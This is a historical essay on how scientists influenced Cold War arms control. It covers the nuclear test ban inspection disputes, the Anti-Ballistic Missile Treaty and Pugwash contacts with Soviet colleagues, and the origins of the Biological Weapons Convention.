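Khrushchev's offer in December 1962 thus restored an earlier Soviet position that his government had withdrawn, though he believed it matched an American one. According to his letter, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that Washington might accept two to four inspections. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean recalled that Kuznetsov had read him a memorandum from Khrushchev demanding at most two or three stations and two or three inspections. Dean's account is plausible because the figure matches the earlier Soviet offer, but Khrushchev had said that Dean himself made the promise.

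American and Soviet officials held ten meetings in January 1963 without agreeing on the number of automatic stations or inspections. The Americans thought seven stations might be enough, but the Soviets would not go beyond three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the United States had come down to seven inspections while the Soviet Union stayed at three.

A simple calculation shows why the difference mattered. American research suggested that 10 to 15 Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified. Suppose a government hides three nuclear tests among 12 such earthquakes, and inspectors choose sites at random from the 15 events. With three inspections, they have about a 52% chance of visiting at least one test site. With seven, the chance is about 88%. Either might deter a cautious government, but seismologists cannot determine from their data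 how much risk of cheating is tolerable. Richards and Zavales criticize the whole debate on the same grounds, because officials asked technical experts to decide an essentially political matter.

Agreement on five inspections might not have produced a treaty either, because a comprehensive treaty probably lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. On the day the January talks ended, Teller told influential Republican congressmen that accepting the current Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Romney testified in March that decoupling could weaken a signal 200-fold.

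### What the 1963 treaty kept

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the sea, and for the first time did not ask for an underground moratorium as well. When negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July, the Americans tried once more for a comprehensive ban. Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, asked to meet Soviet colleagues and learned that they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. The negotiators finished on 25 July.

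The Limited Test Ban Treaty has five short articles. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and anywhere else if radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing state's territory. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The treaty does not provide for black boxes, control posts or inspections, because the parties assumed they could detect prohibited tests by national technical means.

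The text was nearly identical to a draft that the United States and Britain had proposed on 27 August 1962, shortly before the Pugwash conference in London. Eisenhower had suggested a narrower version, covering the lower atmosphere and the ocean, in April 1959. The black boxes had become part of Soviet policy and a subject of official talks, but they were dropped before the final draft because it did not ban the tests they were meant to monitor.

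### Who can claim the treaty

British Pugwash nevertheless gives some of the credit for the treaty to the London meeting and the discussions that followed. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarises research that cites people closely involved in the negotiations who credited the conferences. He adds that the research was a literature review, not a detailed case study. Kraft and Sachse trace the basic story of Pugwash's success to its participants and to biographies of its leading figures. The story may still be true, but participants were better placed to know what they had proposed than why Khrushchev changed his mind.

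The dates count against the larger version of the claim. The Western draft came before the London conference, and the Soviet Union had made its inspection offer in 1961. The black boxes seem to have given both governments a reason to resume detailed talks on underground tests, but those talks failed and the treaty went ahead without the boxes. At most, Pugwash probably helped keep negotiations going during the winter of 1962–63.

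There is a stronger case that protest against fallout shaped the treaty's scope. The treaty bans tests in the environments where they spread debris most widely, and its clause on debris crossing borders addresses the same concern. After the heavy testing of 1961 and 1962, scientists warned about radioactive iodine in milk. In a *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, sent before the missile crisis, Kennedy gave fallout as the reason for banning these tests first. Pauling's petition was part of the pressure over fallout, and he received the Nobel Peace Prize just as the treaty took effect. But his influence is hard to separate from that of other campaigners, and testing continued for five years after the petition, apart from a pause between 1958 and 1961.

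The missile crisis does more to explain the timing. Barth thinks it made the two leaders readier to compromise, as do Richards and Zavales. But it did not settle the terms, since the inspection talks broke down three months later. The limited ban also did little to constrain the armed forces. American strategy had begun to rely less on very large warheads, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification on condition that an extensive underground programme continued. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

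Scientists had their clearest effect on the treaty through official channels. In 1958 they agreed that states could detect tests in the air and the sea fairly easily, and the 1963 treaty bans both. Their disagreement about underground tests gave opponents of a wider ban a respectable technical argument. Bethe and Teller therefore both influenced the result, although they wanted opposite things. The case supports the claim in epistemic community theory that experts have more influence when they agree. It also shows that a group of dissenting experts can be enough to stop a proposal that powerful officials already dislike.

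### The return of seismic monitoring

The failure to agree on underground tests transformed seismology. Barth calculates that American government funding for the field rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The United States set up about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them abroad, and seismologists found a much better way to identify explosions, by comparing waves that travel along the Earth's surface with waves that travel through its interior. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong interior waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. By the late 1960s, researchers could monitor underground tests at the level the United States had wanted in 1963.

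No comprehensive treaty followed for almost thirty years, so poor monitoring cannot have been the only obstacle; governments also still wanted to test. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members were appointed by governments, to design an international exchange of seismic data. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that a Soviet diplomat had offered something similar in January 1963, when he handed the Americans a list of 73 seismic stations whose data could go to an international centre. The group ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, after treaty negotiations had opened. One design for the third trial had about 20 seismic arrays and 30 single stations.

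The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 50 primary seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones. Other stations detect sound in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles, and all of them send data to a centre in Vienna. Many run unattended and use seals and digital signatures to reveal tampering, the problem Macmillan had raised. The design resembles the black boxes and may have come from them, but the American panel of 1959 is an equally plausible source, and the experts' group also had two decades in which it could have worked out the design itself.

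The treaty also resolves the dispute over who can order an inspection. Any party may request one, and it goes ahead if at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members approve. Inspections have no annual quota, the suspected state cannot veto them, and a suspicious signal does not trigger one automatically.

Negotiators in Geneva failed to reach consensus on the treaty's text in August 1996. Its supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. The treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them are missing: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and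 Iran. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The monitoring system already operates provisionally. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), judges it more effective than the negotiators expected, but short-notice inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. Inspectors therefore cannot visit the site where the United States alleges that China conducted a very low-yield test in June 2020, and the seismic data are inconclusive. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response to alleged Chinese and Russian tests. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both countries deny the tests. Decoupling also remains a concern. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment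 with conventional explosives in a tunnel, intended to make decoupled tests easier to detect.

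## Carrying an argument to a rival government before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the test ban talks, American and Soviet scientists disagreed about measurements. During the 1960s some of them took up a question that seismic measurements could not settle, which was whether a country becomes safer by defending its cities against nuclear missiles. Many American advisers concluded that it does not, and from 1964 they argued the point with Soviet colleagues. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which prohibited each of them from defending its whole territory with missiles that intercept incoming nuclear missiles. Supporters of Track II dialogue often cite the treaty as a model of what unofficial talks can achieve.

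### Why a defence could make both sides less safe

The American argument was about strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons. Each superpower wanted to be able to hit back after a surprise attack, because an enemy that expected retaliation would have no reason to attack. Missile defences weaken the threat of retaliation, and they are more effective against a weakened retaliation than against a full first strike.

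Suppose States A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles. B thinks it can deter A as long as 200 of its warheads would get through after a surprise attack. Such an attack would destroy 700 of B's missiles and leave 300, so B feels secure. A then builds 250 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying a warhead. Together they would stop about 200 of B's 300 remaining warheads.

| | Warheads reaching A without a defence | Warheads reaching A with 250 interceptors |
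|---|---|---|
| B fires first, with 1,000 missiles | 1,000 | 800 |
| B retaliates, with 300 surviving missiles | 300 | 100 |

B now needs 400 surviving missiles to get 200 warheads through. If three in ten still survive an attack, B must have about 1,333 missiles. B's planners cannot test A's interceptors, and a cautious planner would assume all 250 work. B would then want 450 surviving missiles, which would require a force of 1,500. If the interceptors proved useless, A would have paid for a defence and would face 450 retaliatory warheads instead of 300.

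The defence would also make a crisis more dangerous. B could land 800 warheads on A by firing first but only 100 by waiting. A's leaders might believe their country could survive 100. Both governments would have more reason to fire early, and each would know this about the other.

Disarmament would also become harder. If both sides cut their forces to 200 missiles, only 60 of B's would survive an attack, and A could aim four interceptors at each one.

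The reasoning holds only if extra warheads are cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, nobody can build a nearly perfect shield, and both governments want to deter a war more than they want to be able to win one. The last condition was doubtful in the early 1960s because Soviet military planners still hoped to strike first if they saw an American attack coming.

### American advisers and the 1964 paper

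Several of the American critics had worked on missile defence. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, had directed the staff of a study of civil and missile defence for Eisenhower in 1957. *The emergence of cooperation* quotes him recalling his conclusion that no defensive effort could prevent an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union tried to match it. Jack Ruina, also an electrical engineer, had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency while it studied ways to intercept missiles.

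Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann took the argument to the twelfth Pugwash conference, which opened in Udaipur, India, on 27 January 1964. Their paper in the proceedings, *Ballistic Missile Defense and the Arms Race*, is only four pages long. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, writes that American scientists told their Soviet colleagues in 1964 that ABM systems would fail against a determined adversary and would start a race between offence and defence, so the two countries should limit them by treaty.

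An American official had already made a similar proposal to the Soviet government before Udaipur, although his reported argument was about feasibility and expense. On 16 January William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to a passage from Dobrynin's memoirs quoted in Nazarkin (2021), Foster suggested that both countries could renounce major ABM systems, which he expected to cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion.

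The Soviet scientists at Udaipur rejected the proposal. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, explained why at a later meeting in Moscow. According to *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), the American record of that meeting, now in the National Security Archive, he recalled that his side had not even thought the idea worth analysing. They assumed that nobody could ban defences without also limiting offensive weapons. Memories of wartime destruction were too vivid for them to put such a ban to the Soviet public, "let alone to ourselves". They also had a military reason to object, since the United States had far more long-range missiles in 1964 and a ban on defences alone would have preserved that lead.

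Rani Martin (2022) examines what happened next in a case study of Pugwash's influence on the ABM Treaty. She relies mainly on Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of how scientists and peace activists influenced Soviet policy. Accounts of Millionshchikov's views vary, but two Americans who met him several times thought he went from deeply sceptical in January 1964 to more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings.

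### The study group and the official offer

Those meetings grew into a separate bilateral body, the Soviet-American Disarmament Studies group. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side. Adler says the group first met in 1965 and lasted ten years. Martin thinks this extra contact was essential for persuading the Soviet scientists, and that Pugwash had made it possible by introducing the two sides. Kubbig (1998, *Amerikastudien*) similarly describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers, but finds that the conferences, though important as a forum, had limits.

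One weakness was that the contact was irregular. When the group met in Moscow in December 1967, Doty opened by regretting that the two sides had not kept in close touch for three years. During that gap the official channel became more active. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) explains that President Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive ABM race but feared that conservatives would punish him for holding back alone. He and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, therefore proposed a joint limit.

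In June 1967 they met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara told him that the United States would answer a Soviet defence by adding offensive weapons. Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and that the real problem was offensive weapons. Three years after Udaipur, he still held the view that Soviet scientists had expressed there, so even if those scientists had changed their minds in 1964, they had not yet persuaded him.

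In September McNamara announced a light American system, Sentinel, to protect the country against China. He argued in the same speech that a heavy defence against the Soviet Union would be futile. Ruina later told the Soviet group that their country's ABM programme had made it hard for Americans to argue against deployment.

The study group resumed with the knowledge of both governments. In a letter to McNamara that October, Doty (1967) reported an invitation to Moscow and said Kosygin had reportedly approved the idea. On 5 December the American scientists met officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and Foster's agency. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all the scientists thought the most useful result would be to get the Soviet government to begin official talks. By then they were trying to revive an American offer that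 Moscow had left unanswered.

### Moscow, December 1967

Seven American and ten Soviet participants met for three days at the House of Scientists. The Americans included Doty, Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, who was still at Harvard. Several other people sat at the back and did not speak. Martin reports that Soviet officials were present.

Doty argued that the balance was stable because both sides were safe as long as each could retaliate and neither could disarm the other. A thin ABM system would not upset this balance, he said, but the other side might suspect that it would grow. As a current example, the defence analyst George Rathjens told the meeting that the United States was developing missiles with several warheads each in response to Soviet ABM work, and was perhaps overreacting.

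Alexander Shchukin, a Soviet engineer, doubted that ABM systems had caused this development and defended missile defence as moral at any level of armament. Anatoly Blagonravov, a rocket specialist, accepted that defences might increase the number of offensive missiles. But he expected both countries to keep improving the accuracy and reliability of their missiles whether or not they faced a defence. He had a good point, since the United States kept adding warheads after the 1972 treaty limited the defences they were meant to overwhelm.

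Wiesner, who had once suggested that each side keep only 100 to 200 missiles, raised the concern that ABM systems would be extremely unsettling after such deep cuts. Shchukin observed that a defence thin enough to leave the balance unchanged would be a cobweb, useless against a missile attack. Millionshchikov wanted a definition of "thin", because no conceivable system would be thick enough to stop everything.

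The Soviet participants were pleased that the Americans would now discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. The historian Vladimir Khvostov contrasted this with what he had heard at Udaipur. Wiesner conceded that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of ABM systems, and Millionshchikov welcomed the shift in their views. His own views had shifted too, since his agenda for the meeting included ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them thin. Persuasion therefore went both ways, not only from the Americans to the Soviet scientists. The Soviet side came to accept limits on defence, and the American scientists stopped treating defence as a separate subject.

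Some of the discussion was almost as detailed as a treaty. Doty thought the simplest arrangement would be small ABM systems with the same number of interceptors and radars on each side. He also asked whether the two countries should treat the defence of missile silos separately, since it protects the ability to retaliate. Wiesner thought launchers were the only practical thing to count. Khvostov agreed with him that the first stage of an agreement should not require inspection.

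But the participants spent most of the second day on the Vietnam War, which the Soviets among them called an obstacle to any agreement. A Soviet chemist, Alexander Vinogradov, complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. At the end of 1967, Millionshchikov still thought it was too early to take the group's questions to his government. If he recommended them to a Soviet leader, he said, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not yet have the answers. His explanation is unusually direct evidence about access, because it shows that he expected a leader to listen to him.

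### The American debate and the SALT talks

In the United States, scientists had begun to make the case in public. In March 1968, *Scientific American* published *Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems* by Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, and Hans Bethe, who had helped present the decoupling theory in the test ban talks. They explained how an attacker could confuse Sentinel with decoys and clouds of metal strips, or blind its radars by exploding a warhead high above them. They argued that China could learn to use such methods and that the Soviet Union would respond to Sentinel by expanding its forces.

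Some scientists supported ABM systems, but they were less visible than the opponents. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured deployment, complained that about 90% of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence opposed it. Residents near the planned sites objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. In March 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a system of a dozen sites intended mainly to protect missile silos. That August the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote in its favour.

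The Soviet government had agreed in 1968 to hold Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Maurer shows how the narrow Senate vote affected the American position. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, regarded ABM technology as an American strength and wanted all 12 sites. Once they saw that Congress would not soon pay for more than two, they preferred to hold the Soviet Union to the same number. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted very low limits because they thought the weapons were destabilising, so both camps could support the same proposal.

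In April 1970 the United States proposed no more than one or two ABM bases on each side, and Soviet negotiators immediately accepted low limits in principle. But when it seemed that Congress might fund more silo defences, Laird and Packard at the Pentagon pressed for four American bases to one Soviet base. American negotiators later lowered the proposed ratio to two to one. Nixon and Kissinger, now his national security adviser, eventually decided that Moscow would accept only equality.

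Offensive weapons caused a longer deadlock. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to combine an ABM treaty with some limits on offensive missiles, and those limits became a separate five-year agreement. By then the two sides had almost reversed their positions of 1964. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes a bargain in which ABM systems concerned the Soviets most, while Washington was trying to halt the growth of Soviet offensive forces.

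### The argument in the treaty's text

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. In the preamble to the ABM Treaty, the parties declared that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war, the two claims that make up the stability argument. The table compares the main articles with the scientists' case.

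| Article | Rule | Relation to the scientists' case |
|---|---|---|
| I | Neither party may deploy a defence of its national territory or provide a base for one | Both countries remain open to retaliation |
| III | Each may have two sites, one around its capital and one around missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each | Small, equal defences, as Doty had suggested in Moscow |
| V | Neither may develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space, or mobile systems on land | A rapid expansion becomes harder |
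| XII | Each checks the other by national technical means and may not interfere with the other's monitoring or conceal things to impede it | No on-site inspection, which Wiesner and Khvostov had thought unnecessary at first |
| XV | Either may withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests | None; Pentagon and White House officials wanted it |

With 200 interceptors, even a perfect American system could have stopped the missiles from fewer than one in ten of the roughly 2,350 Soviet launchers that Cameron lists under the companion agreement. Article I is therefore the clearest expression of the scientists' reasoning. Article III owes more to circumstances, because the Soviet Union had already built a system around Moscow and Congress had paid for sites near American silos. Officials who took the stability argument furthest wanted no ABM sites at all.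 They pointed out that a ban would also be easier to verify, because analysts using satellites would not have to distinguish permitted tests from forbidden ones. Laird and Packard insisted on keeping a base and the right to test.

A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, where it shut the system down within months of completing it. The treaty also required each country to place new early-warning radars along the edge of its territory, facing outwards, so that they could not easily guide interceptors. In the 1980s the Soviet Union broke this rule by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. A group of Americans visited it in 1987 and concluded that it had nothing to do with managing a missile defence, as one of them recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025).

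Maurer finds that Soviet delegates and American supporters of stability thought the treaty's withdrawal clause unnecessary, while officials who hoped for a better defence later wanted a way out. In November 2001 Burr, in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, described the George W. Bush administration as determined to dispose of the treaty's strict limits. Bush gave notice under the clause the following month, and the treaty lapsed in June 2002.

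### Testing the chain from Udaipur to the Kremlin

The case for Pugwash's influence is that American scientists developed the stability argument and persuaded Soviet scientists of it, and that those scientists persuaded Soviet leaders, who then agreed to the treaty. Martin breaks the case for Track II dialogue into six claims and rates how well this history supports each.

| Claim about unofficial talks | Martin's rating of the evidence |
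|---|---|
| They produce new policy ideas | None |
| They change participants' preferences | Strong |
| Those changes would not have happened otherwise | Weak |
| Participants change government policy by relaying ideas | Weak |
| They share information and build relationships | None for information, strong for relationships |
| They advance solutions both sides can accept | Weak |

Her first rating fits Adler's account of an idea that Americans developed at home before it spread. The second may be too generous, because the best evidence concerns one man and the 1967 record shows that Shchukin, at least, still rejected much of the argument. But Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* recounts a letter that a group of Soviet scientists sent to the Federation of American Scientists in 1983, after President Reagan had called for a new missile defence. In it, they recalled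 that American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such defences were futile and counterproductive. The writers wanted American support against Reagan's plan and so had a reason to stress the shared past, but they were also describing the beliefs of their own senior colleagues.

Soviet scientists might have reached the same view without the meetings. They could read American journals, and Evangelista found that some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash turned against ABM systems after reading and thinking about them. Martin replies that published American arguments concerned American interests, whereas in person the Americans could explain why a limit would serve the Soviet Union and could return to the subject when their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced. Her reply is plausible, but it credits the meetings more with making the case persuasive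 and speeding the change than with causing it.

The link to Soviet leaders is the weakest. Evangelista shows that the scientists had personal and institutional ties to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the officials responsible for arms control. Von Hippel goes further, crediting Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to persuade their government. But Martin finds very little evidence that scientists raised the subject directly with leaders. Notes of a 1994 conversation with Evangelista, published by Russian Peace and Democracy as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, record his disappointment with what the Soviet archives held.

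Leaders might also have learned of the argument by watching the scientists. When a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about ABM limits at a 1967 conference, the leadership learned of the dispute. Garwin recalls in Peace Magazine that the Americans were sometimes left alone in the Moscow meeting room. A Soviet colleague assured them that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording them.

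In a draft report to his academy in September 1972, Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty and the Limited Test Ban Treaty among the agreements he said had resulted from Pugwash proposals. The report is quoted in a presentation from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Yet in 1967, four years after the test ban treaty, Vinogradov had told the Moscow meeting that none of the proposals had been put into effect. Millionshchikov was reviewing 15 years of work for the institution that supported it, so his list is poor evidence that Pugwash caused the agreements.

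### Other reasons to sign

Soviet leaders may simply have doubted that their defences would work, in which case they could gain an agreement by giving up very little. Martin thinks this is about as likely as Evangelista's view that many officials were still optimistic and that the stability argument made the difference. One reader of her study questioned how this fit her conclusion that unofficial talks can have "very large effects". When another asked whether the talks had been necessary for the treaty or had only contributed to it, Martin replied that the treaty might have come about without Pugwash. She thought that if the talks had any effect, it was because Soviet enthusiasm for strict limits depended on them.

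Martin separates these two explanations slightly too sharply. American scientists told their Soviet colleagues both that defences were dangerous and that they would fail, so the Americans may have contributed to the doubts. But the simpler explanation is that Soviet engineers learned from their own disappointing programme.

The Soviet Union had other motives. Adler lists fear of America's technological lead, a wish to make nuclear parity official, better relations with the West and savings for the civilian economy. According to Evangelista and other research that Martin cites, Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted some arms control success. Soviet strategy was moving from striking first in a crisis to deterring an attack, partly because of changes within the military. This made leaders more receptive to the stability argument, regardless of who made it. Martin adds that they may have used American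 language about stability because it helped them negotiate. Their statements show that they understood the argument, but they may not have believed it.

Cameron explains the 1972 agreements by the political pressures on Nixon in Washington. The backlash against the Vietnam War had become a revolt against military spending, and by late 1970 Nixon had made little progress with Vietnam or China. He needed a success, so he sped up the arms talks. Cameron considers the agreements the best deal Nixon could get, given the opposition in Congress to new weapons. Burr's documents similarly show that Nixon's officials valued the ABM Treaty as a check on the Soviet threat. Kissinger had heard the stability argument in Moscow, but Maurer quotes him as aiming in 1969 for "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

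American politics does not rule out scientific influence, because Senate critics attacked Safeguard as technically unworkable as well as expensive, and scientists had supplied much of that case. Their influence is easier to trace through Congress than through the Kremlin, because congressional opposition changed the Pentagon's position, which in turn changed the American proposal. But officials already knew the technical objections when Johnson's administration announced Sentinel in 1967. Those objections came close to stopping the programme in the Senate only after the Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending.

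## Working with officials on the biological and chemical weapons bans

Scientists who worked on biological and chemical weapons spent more of their time with officials from many countries than did the critics of missile defence, who had to win over a rival government. The officials they worked with were deciding what to negotiate and, later, how to word the treaties. Much the same network worked on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Both treaties forbid states to develop, make or store an entire class of weapons, but only the chemical one has inspectors.

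The main source is Perry Robinson, a British chemist who joined the work in 1968 and called his conclusions tentative. Pringle (2021) describes him as a world authority on biological and chemical weapons. Letters and government papers confirm parts of the biological story, but much of the chemical story rests on his account alone.

### Doubts about inspection

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons, but countries could still make and store them. Some members had reserved a right to retaliate in kind, and the United States had never ratified the protocol. In August 1959, 26 scientists from East and West discussed these weapons at the fifth Pugwash conference, which Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist at the World Health Organization (WHO), helped plan. Mikhail Dubinin, a Soviet chemist, gave an estimate of the lethal dose of a new family of nerve agents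 whose chemical identity Western governments still kept secret. The US Army did not publish its own estimates until about 20 years later.

The participants concluded that almost any country might produce such weapons and that controlling them by inspection would be "incomparably more difficult" than controlling nuclear arms. They therefore recommended steps that did not depend on inspecting weapons plants: every country should join the Geneva Protocol and drop its reservations, and governments should end secrecy in microbiology and toxicology. They also suggested a permanent UN scientific commission, which could investigate claims that a country had used the weapons.

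For five years Pugwash did little more on the subject. In 1962 one of its working groups decided that inspection procedures designed for nuclear weapons would also be adequate for biological and chemical ones. Perry Robinson found this astonishing and thought physicists had too much influence on the discussion. Partly for that reason, biologists wanted their own forum.

Pugwash scientists found a model for inspections in Western Europe. West Germany had renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in 1954, and a small team from the Western European Union, a defence alliance, visited laboratories on the continent to check production records and research trends. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had visited the inspectors' headquarters in Paris. At the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, he, Kaplan and several others discussed the scheme on the beach and proposed trying it in a few countries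 from both blocs and neutral Europe.

### Trial inspections and SIPRI

Pugwash formed its biological warfare study group in 1964 to work out the details. The group had held seven meetings by 1969, with 64 people from 16 countries. Czechoslovakia, Sweden, Denmark and Austria took an interest in the trial inspections. A senior official from the Western European scheme advised the group on the questionnaires laboratories should complete before a visit.

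Pugwash could not afford this kind of research, but the Swedish government was planning a peace research institute and had asked Pugwash and others for advice. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) opened in 1966 with money from the Swedish parliament and took over the group's projects. Carl-Göran Hedén, a Swedish microbiologist, ran the trial inspections in different parts of Europe. SIPRI also sponsored work on detecting microbes quickly. The study group hoped that if scientists did this work internationally, armed forces would have less reason to do it in secret.

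SIPRI also produced a six-volume study, *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare*. Large governments had their own specialists, so SIPRI wrote the study for the others. It told its writers to imagine their reader as a technical adviser to the Egyptian delegation in Geneva, where disarmament talks on both kinds of weapon began in 1968. The volumes appeared between 1971 and 1975, but SIPRI started sending draft chapters to delegations in late 1968, in time to be useful in the talks.

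### One treaty or two

The United States was using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, so a ban on chemical weapons had little chance. Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist, had proposed a treaty on germ weapons alone in *The Washington Post* in 1966. The study group had decided in October 1965 to leave chemical weapons aside because they were too well established for governments to accept limits on them soon.

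SIPRI opposed dealing with chemical and biological weapons separately. It took up a Pugwash working group's 1965 argument that chemical and biological agents form a continuous spectrum from the temporarily incapacitating to the highly lethal. On this argument, soldiers and the public would not keep to a line drawn across that spectrum, and if one kind of agent came into use, others might follow. SIPRI also feared that a treaty covering only biological weapons would appear to condone the chemical warfare then going on in Vietnam. Perry Robinson adds that the taboo against poison and disease is ancient and covers both with little distinction, so treating them separately might weaken the taboo against each.

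The British government took the opposite view. On 1 July 1968 Fred Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, was still telling Parliament that the Geneva talks should consider chemical and biological weapons (Hansard, 1968). On 12 July he told the cabinet that progress on chemical weapons was difficult while the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Britain submitted a working paper on biological weapons alone on 6 August, according to a list of documents in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. British officials hoped that joining a biological treaty would make it harder for the United States to stay outside the protocol. The United States ratified both in 1975.

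SIPRI was less consistent than its public position suggests. Before Britain made its proposal, people in the network had encouraged British ministers to support the plan and told them about the trial inspections. Perry Robinson reports both the opposition and the encouragement, then credits Pugwash with helping to bring about the separate treaty. The encouragement may well have helped, but the network could have claimed some credit whichever course the government took, because it had argued for both.

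A letter from 1969 is better evidence, because its writer could not have known how the negotiations would end. John Humphrey, a British immunologist in the study group, wrote to Meselson on 31 May from the National Institute for Medical Research (1969). He had just spent an hour with C. G. Hope-Jones, the Foreign Office official largely responsible for drafting the British treaty. Hope-Jones agreed that the preamble to the 1968 proposals had been a tactical mistake, because it criticised the Geneva Protocol's shortcomings instead of stressing its achievements. He read out a new preamble close to what the two scientists wanted. Mulley presented the draft in Geneva on 10 July, along with a draft Security Council resolution (for his announcement to Parliament, see Hansard (1969)).

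The two scientists heard a draft treaty six weeks before other governments saw it, which few outsiders get to do. But Hope-Jones conceded less on tear gas, and more or less told Humphrey that he knew more about American policy than either scientist did.

### Nixon's decision

Henry Kissinger also came to the subject through Pugwash. In May 1967 he was at a meeting on European security in Marianske Lazne, Czechoslovakia, while the biological study group met in the same town. Perry Robinson writes that Meselson introduced Kissinger there to serious thinking about controlling biological weapons. The two were already colleagues at Harvard, so they might have had the conversation even without Pugwash.

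Two years later Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) describes him consulting Meselson after they ran into each other at an airport. It also mentions a petition against biological warfare that Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign. After *The New York Times* exaggerated the connection by describing the two men as close friends and neighbours, Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger that he did not know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge.

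Meselson had other ways to reach the White House. The Meselson Archive's *1969* lists a letter that Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff sent him in July about a proposed paper on the Geneva Protocol. In August Kissinger received a letter about a scientific conference on chemical and biological warfare. Meselson was also active in Congress. In May Paul Doty, who had led the American side of the missile defence talks, telephoned the office of Solly Zuckerman, a senior British scientific adviser, to say that Meselson had turned the Senate debate around.

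Kissinger also had to deal with government agencies. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) shows him chairing a policy review on 30 October with officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the arms control agency. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for a review that spring and favoured giving up biological weapons, but the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option.

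On 25 November Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and limited American research to defence. He also promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first and said he would send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the offensive biological programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years. The United States destroyed its stockpile of biological weapons over the next three years.

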